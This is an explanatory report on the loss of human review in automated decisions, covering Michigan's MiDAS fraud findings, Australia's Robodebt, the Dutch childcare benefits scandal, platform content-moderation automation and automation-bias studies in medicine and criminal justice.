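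The agency appears to have averaged Khadija Cole's earnings, finding that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in spring 2014. It demanded that she repay $362 for each week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole said she never saw the questionnaires, though someone often logged in to her account, and she later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy. Her case is therefore weak evidence of a false accusation, but it shows how repayments and penalties added up.

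CSG Government Solutions, a contractor, had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them. This reluctance had also been a kind of check on those findings.

### How many findings were wrong

Michigan later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and reviewers reversed 44% of those.

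Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) headlines a higher figure, 93%, which comes from the first batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it, 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the unappealed automatic findings.

According to the state, most reversals involved claimants who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, so part of the 85% reversal rate reflects a blanket rule rather than a new review of the facts. But fraud requires intent, and the court notes that MiDAS had no way of determining it. Claimants who had made an honest mistake owed repayment of the benefits but not the additional penalty of four times that amount.

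Even after a person had worked on the case, 44% of findings were wrong, compared with 85% of automatic findings. The investigators may not account for that gap, because their cases may have differed from the start and claimants' silence probably decided more of the automatic ones. Halfway through this part of the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. Staff who made findings could also use the same if-then rules as the software, and an investigator who did so with only the software's wage figures could correct few of its errors.

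The number of automatic findings is disputed. The 2017 count puts them at 64% of the total, but the court cites an earlier agency estimate of about 14.8%. The two counts may be based on different definitions of "automatic", because MiDAS logged each stage of a case separately. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee had to type in his old handwritten answers and open the investigation. About four hours later, the software moved the case from "pending" to "closed", though another employee swore that she had decided it herself.

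### What brought the examiner back

Michigan turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Claimants had sued in federal court that April, and in July state auditors had criticised the agency's handling of returned mail. Local reporters, including at FOX 17, were also covering the story (*New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). It isn't clear which of these pressures mattered most. In November the federal Department of Labor found that the state had broken federal law by finding fraud without having staff assess claimants' credibility and intent.

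MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016) records votes of 108 to 0 and 37 to 0 for banning sanctions that no human had examined. WGVU News' *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK* (2017) notes that this wrote into law a change the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had made in 2015. The agency settled the federal lawsuit in February 2017. It agreed to send its fraud findings by post as well as email, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

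The current wording comes from a later act, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5166* (2017). Under it, an employee or agent "must examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was wilful or intentional. The agency must also have weekly wages from the employer before it finds fraud over unreported earnings. The act cuts the usual penalty to the amount overpaid, or 1.5 times that amount for a repeat violation. Investigators often went wrong with averaged wages, so the rule on weekly wages may protect claimants as much as the rule on human examination does.

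Both rules were still in the state's code in July 2025, as published by the Michigan Legislature, so the restored check has lasted about ten years. But it applies only to findings of fraud, and claimants can also lose money while they are merely under suspicion. According to an audit of the pandemic period reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed most of them by December 2022, partly through rules built into MiDAS. It had made no payments in nearly 80% of the roughly 800,000 cases still open. Many of those unpaid claims may have come from impostors, but any genuine claimants among them went without money even though nobody had found them guilty of fraud.

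In November 2026 Michigan launched a new benefits platform, MiUI. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that the state wants to automate standard procedures so staff can focus more on complex claims. The changeover is already an early test of that aim. It may make some workers' regular reports look late, according to *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026). These workers may get a questionnaire, as people MiDAS flagged for suspected fraud did, but the agency has promised to review each situation individually and expects to excuse most of them. The results will depend largely on how it treats unanswered questionnaires.

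### Paying people back

The 2017 review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, but damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The state took his tax refund anyway the next June, then declared its findings void in September and returned the money. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people like him could sue the state for damages.

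The two sides reached a $20 million settlement that October, and the Court of Claims approved it in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The settlement covers about 3,000 people, so the average payment can't exceed about $6,700. The 2017 review had covered 49,910 people. One reason for the difference is that an earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

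Claimants who sued officials personally had less success. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity, reasoning that these claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

The Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for people who had under-reported their wages while receiving welfare payments. Officials had previously done this by hand, reviewing about 20,000 files a year, according to an official overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A compliance officer read each file, dealt with the recipient, and could use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed.

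According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the new process used software to divide a recipient's income for the whole tax year by the number of fortnights in the year and compare the average with what she had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited her to show that she had not under-reported, and demanded money back if she failed to. The debt could also carry an automatic 10% penalty, according to text reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. The recipient now had to do what the officer used to do, without the officer's legal powers. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, she might need payslips from a job she had left years before.

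Suppose Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. He correctly reports that he is earning nothing.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's real pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
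| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on his real pay | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed pay | Not claimed | A$150 |

The software calculates that Ben was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. With the penalty, he faces a demand for A$6,435, although he owes nothing.

Suppose a second man earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming the same benefit. His annual income is also A$26,000, and he really does owe A$5,850. An officer couldn't tell the two men apart from their tax records, but could with one call to the employer. An academic who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits few people without standard full-time hours. It is particularly bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

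The New Daily (2023) puts the money wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. That is about A$2,000 each.

### Warnings that did not stop it

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In January and February 2015, it told the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, that the law would need to change. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved as a budget measure that March omitted both the averaging and the legal obstacle.

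The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, traced how warnings about the scheme had no effect. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director in the compliance branch who objected to the lack of testing in 2014. It also describes public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns, some of whom left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of another department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal.

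Outside checks failed too. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. After heavy press criticism, the government paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded that April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Commission cleared the other four people referred to it and said there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute Withnell or Wilson.

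A 2019 Federal Court ruling and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General that September ended Australia's Robodebt scheme, which had run for about four years with one pause. The government cancelled debts based on income averaging and promised refunds. It agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020 and to a further A$475 million in compensation in September 2025.

Whether human checks have returned for good is less clear in Australia than in Michigan. The government promised not to raise debts solely from averaged annual income, but this does not require an officer to examine each debt. The Royal Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government accepted all the commission's recommendations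 at least in principle. A monitoring body could catch a faulty scheme earlier if officials give it more information than they gave the Ombudsman.

### Dutch officials who did read the files

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that human review does not always prevent wrongful fraud findings. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Non-Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

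The rules then left these officials little room to help. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit from those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share. A parent who received €10,000 in benefit and was missing receipts for €200 could owe the full €10,000. An official might read her file carefully, see that she had made a small mistake, and still send the demand. Thousands of families fell into debt.

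The country's highest administrative court had accepted this reading of the law for years and dropped it only in October 2019. By then, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL had uncovered much of the affair, and members of parliament were pressing the government for documents. A parliamentary inquiry committee called the result an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Affected parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

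The Dutch remedy therefore differed from Michigan's. Dutch officials had been involved all along, and the 2019 ruling gave them the power to reclaim an amount in proportion to the mistake.

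## Content moderation queues

Before Michigan and Australia automated their fraud findings, officials examined individual files. Staff at large social networks never examined every post, because people post far more than any staff could look at. Moderators did make most of the decisions to remove posts, but on TikTok the share made by software rose from 9% in late 2020 to 97% in spring 2026.

### From upload to appeal

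Suppose Ana films a street protest where a man is bleeding from the head, then uploads the video to TikTok. TikTok removes violence shown for shock value but allows videos that document violent protests, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2021). Her video is therefore allowed, though it looks similar to videos that TikTok removes.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes how the company screens a video before it appears. Software examines the video's images, sound, title and description, and compares the video with material that TikTok has already removed. If the software finds nothing, the video goes live. If it detects a violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, which TikTok says happens where violations are most clear-cut, such as nudity. If it detects a possible violation with less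 confidence, it sends the video to a moderator, whose screen marks suspicious objects in individual frames. The moderator then posts or removes the video.

Facebook's researchers rank posts for review by likely audience, severity of harm and review time, rather than simply putting the oldest first. A protest video from someone with 40 followers may therefore wait behind a milder one that thousands of people are about to see. While a doubtful post waits, a platform that holds it back may be delaying a lawful video, and one that leaves it up may be showing a harmful video to more people.

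Ana's video can still reach a person after it goes live. TikTok's software may send it for another look if it becomes popular, or a viewer may report it. A report does not guarantee human review, because software also handles clear-cut reports. If TikTok removes the video, Ana can appeal to a moderator. (EU law forbids platforms to decide such complaints solely by automated means.)

Most videos never reach a person by any of these routes. Users posted more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In late 2023, TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2023) put its trust and safety staff at more than 40,000. If 40,000 people watched new videos full time, they would have less than two seconds for each.

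Human reviewers must therefore always have checked only a small share of all posts. Removal figures cannot measure that share, but they can show whether a person or an automated system decides to take a video down.

### TikTok's removals since 2020

TikTok has published enforcement figures for years, and those in the table come from its own reports and news coverage of them. The figures for 2020 and 2024 are from the company's 2021 report and TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024). The 2022 total is from Business Recorder, and the automated count for that year is from The Verge Today's *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos*. The 2025 figures are from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, News Trends and IT-Online, and the 2026 figures are from IT-Online and allAfrica.

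| Period | Videos removed | Automated share | Other removals, per quarter | Reinstated videos as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | 89.1m | 9% | 40.4m | 3.3% |
| April–June 2022 | 113.8m | 42% | about 66m | – |
| July–September 2024 | 147m | over 80% | under 30m | – |
| April–June 2025 | 189m | 87% | about 25m | 3.9% |
| July–September 2025 | 204.5m | 91% | about 18m | – |
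| October–December 2025 | 175.3m | 87% | 22.7m | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0m | 97% | 6.0m | 4.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 188.3m | 97% | 5.0m | 3.3% |

The fourth column is total removals minus automated ones, so it approximates how many removals people made. That number fell by about 92% between spring 2022 and spring 2026, while total removals rose by two-thirds. By spring 2026, TikTok's moderators were removing roughly one video in every 8,500 posted. At Upstart, by contrast, staff handled more loans each year, at least until 2019, even as their share fell.

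Even the initial 9% was probably higher than usual for the time. TikTok said it was relying on automatic removal in some markets, including Brazil and Pakistan, because of the pandemic.

### Did the definition change in 2026?

The automated share rose by almost ten percentage points between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. A wave of spam could cause such a rise, but it would not explain why the number of other removals fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million.

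A change in which countries TikTok counts is a more plausible explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole fall. A joint venture took over the American service on 22 January 2026. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the venture now publishes its own figures. If TikTok's global figures no longer include the United States, they omit moderators' removals of American videos. But to explain the whole fall, those videos would have had to make up nearly three-quarters of all removals by people, and in late 2020 the United States accounted for only 13% of total removals. The worldwide total also rose in early 2026, although losing a large market should have lowered it.

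The last possible explanation for the jump is that "automated" came to cover more cases. IT-Online uses the same description for both quarters, videos "detected and taken down using automated detection technologies". For the following quarter, allAfrica describes the category as "trend models and AI moderation". The change is real if AI moderation means that language models decide cases moderators used to decide, but part of the jump is relabelling if the term includes cases in which a moderator approves a model's recommendation.

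TikTok's figures for the European Union make a real change more plausible. Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025 the company's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content there "without human review", a stricter description than "automated". The EU share is not directly comparable with the worldwide one because it covers advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Global Dating Insights. It still suggests that TikTok could already handle most violations without a person before the global share jumped. Most of the jump probably reflects a transfer of decisions to software, though the published wording allows for some reclassification.

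### Why reinstatements say little about errors

TikTok (2026) responded to criticism of its moderation by citing the share of removed videos it restored, which was under 5%, as data about its accuracy. That share stayed at 4.8% while automation rose from 87% to 97%, and the share then fell. This is weak evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a mistaken removal is normally counted only if the user contests it and wins.

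Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 videos and 60 of the removals are wrong. If 80% of the affected users appeal and all of them win, TikTok reinstates 48 videos, or 4.8%. If 240 removals are wrong but only 20% of the affected users appeal, it again reinstates 48, even though the error rate is four times as high. Stricter review of appeals could also lower the reinstatement share without preventing any mistakes. A smaller problem is that TikTok may restore a video in a later quarter than it removed it.

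TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million, or about 69,000 a day, in the second. A protest video restored a week after its removal may have lost most of its audience.

TikTok reports that checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated removal decisions in Europe as correct. If that rate applied to all automated removals there, about 2.5 million were mistakes over six months. The rate's reliability depends on whether the company rechecked a random sample of removals or only those that users contested.

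None of these figures includes harmful videos that the software missed. In Kenya, witnesses told a parliamentary committee that TikTok's systems handle local languages poorly. According to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, they argued that harassment in Dholuo or Kikuyu often stays up while violations in English are removed at once. Of the videos TikTok removed in Kenya, it took down 99.8% before anyone reported them, but that percentage cannot be used to rebut the witnesses because it excludes videos that stayed up.

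### When platforms sent moderators home

In March 2020, the pandemic forced many moderators out of their offices within days. Their work was hard to do at home, partly because companies did not want them handling private or disturbing material there. On 16 March, YouTube announced that its software would remove more videos without human review and warned users to expect more mistakes.

| YouTube, 2020 | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
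|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 6.1m | about 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June | 11.4m | about 325,000 | about 161,000 | 49% |

YouTube users appealed slightly less than 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The number of videos wrongly removed and later restored nearly quadrupled, while reinstatements rose from 0.7% to only 1.4% of removals. By TikTok's measure, YouTube would have looked highly accurate in the second quarter, even though half of its contested removals were wrong.

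The company had partly chosen this outcome. It said it could either remove less or accept more mistakes, and that it accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals in those areas more than tripled. The figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and a lower threshold for removal, and do not show how the software would have performed at its old settings.

At Facebook, the same shortage left more harmful material online in some categories. The company relied more on people to judge posts about suicide and self-harm. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of these posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to about 275,000 on Instagram. Instagram's total returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter, as review capacity recovered. Users are unlikely to have posted so much less of this material for just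 three months.

By contrast, Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million after the company extended automatic detection to more languages. So losing moderators led to more removals where software could act alone, and fewer where a person had to decide. Reversals are not a useful measure of Facebook's accuracy during this period, because the company could not always offer appeals and the number of appeals fell sharply.

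YouTube and Facebook both brought some moderators back. In September 2020, YouTube's Neal Mohan told the *Financial Times* that people were returning to decisions that needed finer judgement. YouTube removed 7.9 million videos in the third quarter of 2020 and 5.6 million in the last quarter of 2022 (YouTube, 2023). Facebook's hate-speech removals stayed at 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020, so the return of staff did not reverse the growth in automation.

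In November 2020, more than 200 Facebook moderators signed an open letter objecting to being ordered back to the office during the pandemic. They argued that the company's attempt to rely on software had failed and that it should therefore pay and protect the people it still needed.

### What platforms have to tell the European Union

Companies choose what to put in their worldwide reports, but in the EU the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to regularly publish figures on their use of automation, its accuracy and their moderation staff. They must also send an entry to a public database whenever they restrict a post. Each entry records separately whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

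Platforms often report how violations were detected but not whether a person reviewed the content before it was removed. Google counts YouTube's removals by who first detected the violation. Its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists an early figure of 228 million comments removed in the first quarter of 2019, 99.3% of them first flagged by software. Google later revised these numbers because it had recorded some removals incorrectly. Even the correct percentage would not show how many comments a person read before YouTube removed them.

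One entry in the database, in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, concerns a TikTok video posted in May 2026. TikTok restricted it under its misinformation rule and said it had used automated measures both to detect the violation and to decide the case, although its California filing describes misinformation as an area for specialised moderators with extra training. A single entry proves little about the typical case, but it shows that automated decisions extend beyond nudity and other clear-cut violations.

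*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million entries from the first two months of the EU's Digital Services Act Transparency Database. Platforms had detected and decided most of the cases by automated means. X, formerly Twitter, was the exception, reporting only non-automated methods. However, X's entries may be unreliable. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci) compared 353 million entries with eight platforms' own transparency reports and found the most inconsistencies at X. The database can show whether people or automated systems make the decisions only if platforms fill in their entries correctly.

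In May 2024 the European Commission asked X for information after the company's transparency report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than the previous one. The number of EU languages they covered had dropped from 11 to 7. Posts in the other EU languages may be reviewed only by software or by a moderator reading a translation.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. A user who cannot tell the reviewer that her video documents a protest is less likely to win her appeal, and fewer successful appeals make the platform's moderation look more accurate.

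### Meta asks for fewer removals

Meta said in January 2025 that one or two of every ten posts it had removed in December 2024 might have complied with its rules. It stopped scanning for less severe violations, relying on user reports to find them, and raised the confidence level its software had to reach before removing a post. In many cases it also required several reviewers to agree before a removal, so more people reviewed each of these cases even as software searched for fewer violations.

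Meta reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half by early 2025. Violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment also rose slightly. Meta estimates these percentages by having people label a sample of views, including views of posts that nobody flagged, so they are better evidence of missed harm than any count of removals. A comparable sample of removed posts would show how often posts are removed by mistake.

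Governments can counteract Meta's cutback by requiring automation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a small number of countries legally require the company to restrict content automatically at scale. In those cases, hiring more moderators would not be enough to restore human review before a restriction.

### Language models in the queue

Older moderation software usually learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples. When the rule changes, people have to label new ones. A large language model can judge a post against the written rule and give a reason for its decision. OpenAI, promoting this use of GPT-4 in 2023, said it could shorten policy revisions from months to hours.

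Platforms use AI models both to help moderators and to reduce the number of posts they review. TikTok has models that extract factual claims from a video so that a moderator can check the claims without searching for them. Meta reported in 2025 that it used language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Shortening the queue may also improve the remaining reviews, because moderators spend less time on harmless material.

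TikTok argues in its California filing that language models can moderate more precisely, consistently and quickly than people. The evidence from early 2025 did not support the claim about precision. *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a paper from Zefr, whose routing system was discussed earlier, compared people with several models on 1,500 videos. People scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91 on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But human review of the sample cost $974, while one of the best models cost $28.

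Models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy gap may have closed. Even if it hasn't, human review costs 35 times as much as software, so a company could accept somewhat worse decisions and still be better off financially, provided that users and advertisers did not leave over the mistakes.

Some objections to automated moderation do not depend on its average accuracy. Palla and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that a model's decisions can vary with the structure and formatting of a written rule, even if its meaning stays the same. A badly worded instruction could then produce the same mistake across millions of posts before anyone notices. Human moderators also misread rules, but not all in the same way, and one may ask a supervisor what the rule means. Sending the cases a model is unsure about to human reviewers won't catch such a mistake if the model is overconfident,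 as all the smaller models in Hu's tests were.

### Fewer moderators, or moderators elsewhere

TikTok cut just under 500 jobs in Malaysia in October 2024 and linked the cuts to greater use of AI in moderation. In 2025 it moved to close a Berlin team of about 150 people, and that August it put several hundred British jobs at risk. The company said it wanted to concentrate its work in fewer places and use newer technology, and that automation already made about 85% of its removals.

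Moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 with the support of the union ver.di, asking for severance pay and a longer notice period. They objected that their decisions had helped train the software that was replacing them. In Britain, John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called the AI alternatives "hastily developed, immature" and said that cutting moderators would endanger users. The company announced the cuts shortly before a vote on union recognition, which gave the union another reason to distrust the company's explanation.

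TikTok planned to move some of the British work to other European offices and to contractors, so these cuts do not measure a fall in human review. Around 2,000 people in Barcelona lost their jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its arrangement with the contractor Telus, and Meta also said the work was moving elsewhere. Reviewers in another country may do the job equally well, or they may lack the local knowledge to recognise a slur or a political joke. TikTok's recent reference to "thousands" of safety staff is too vague to compare with the 40,000 it reported in 2023.

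There is some evidence of harm at X, which cut moderators after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X had reduced the moderators it employed directly from 107 to 51, and its contract moderators from 2,613 to 2,305. X took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. It had also cut most of its safety engineers, so the delay cannot be attributed to the loss of moderators alone.

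### Sparing people from the worst material

The strongest reason to reduce human review is that the work can injure the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In a later case in Kenya, a doctor diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, who had watched killings and sexual abuse as part of their work.

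Automation can reduce this exposure. TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% during 2024, as software took over more of the removals. Fast removal also protects viewers, and more than 96% of the videos that TikTok's software removed that year came down before anyone had watched them. When a platform has already identified a recording of abuse, having a person view it again causes distress and probably doesn't improve accuracy.

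However, the 60% figure counts removals, not what moderators viewed. A moderator may watch a graphic video and leave it up because it documents a war, or watch many more borderline videos than they remove. As software removes the obvious cases, the queue may consist mainly of material that is both disturbing and hard to judge. Total viewing time and moderators' health would be better measures of whether automation had protected them.

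Automation also shifts some of the exposure to disturbing material onto the workers who label examples for the software to learn from. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a safety filter. One labelled example can help a model judge millions of posts, so total exposure may still be far lower than under human moderation. Labellers need the same limits on viewing time and the same psychological care as moderators.

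## Reviews that take place but change little

An organisation can have people review every case and still lose most of the benefit of review. If reviewers agree with the software whether it is right or wrong, the share of cases reviewed stays at 100%, but wrong decisions go through about as often as they would without them.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a program called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones it would pay for given the patient's diagnosis. When they were not, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

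No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone notice that an unusual symptom justified the test, yet counting signatures would give these denials a review share of 100%. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine claims and applied only after treatment, so it denied nobody care. That is a fair point about medical harm, but a patient whose claim was denied could still be left with the bill.

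Members sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including the argument that their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue and did not rule on how carefully the doctors had worked.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

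Reviewers with plenty of time also accept wrong results. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

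| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images on which the suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between these images and those with a correct suggestion overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

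*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a British experiment in which ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They read the cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the tool missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate on these fell from 71% to 39% when they could see that the tool had marked nothing there.

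Their gaze changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. But readers did not always follow the software. They cleared 39% of the healthy images it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read without it.

Experience protected reviewers more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the false mark. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings. In Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases, according to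 AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately overall with AI support. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the software marks the right place, but it makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer the software misses than if they had worked alone.

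### Why an error gets past a reviewer

These reviews change little partly because errors are rare. Suppose Ana's loan officer reads 100 files a day and the software is wrong about one in 200. The officer would see an error about every other day, and if she accepted every result without reading the file, she would be right 99.5% of the time. Careful reading seldom makes a visible difference, and her lender may never tell her when it does.

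Laboratory studies reproduce the conditions of routine review poorly. In Dratsch's experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used cases in which half the women had cancer, whereas German screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. Radiologists who see abnormal cases that often have more reason to stay alert than colleagues in an ordinary clinic.

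Good software may also lead people to try less. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with poor AI or none. In a later fact-checking experiment, reported in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own judgement. The drop in effort therefore seems real, but how much it harms decisions probably varies a lot between tasks.

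The order in which a reviewer sees things matters too. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the tool gives its assessment first, and the official presses one button to confirm it or another to change it. Officials agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its positive predictions come true. (Some of that agreement may be sensible, because an official can reasonably call an inmate high-risk without expecting him to reoffend.)

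A number on the screen can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. In two experiments, people judged defendants and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when it came first. A lender could apply this by hiding the score until the loan officer has recorded a decision, but the officer would then have to assess every file from scratch, which is the work the score was meant to save.

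Disagreeing also tends to take longer than agreeing. Suppose Ana's officer must finish 20 files an hour, or one every three minutes. Confirming a refusal takes one click, while overturning it requires a written reason and a call to a supervisor, which add 12 minutes. Each override then takes the time she would need for four other files. If she thinks a refusal is probably wrong but isn't certain, she has a strong incentive to let it stand. The lender may have introduced the written reason to make her decisions more careful, but it only makes her more careful about overturning refusals, because she can confirm them without giving a reason.

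### Corrections in the wrong places

Making it easy for reviewers to change decisions does not solve the problem if they change the wrong ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict on a scale of 100 how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each pupil, participants received nine facts and an estimate from a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely and did so 63% of the time.

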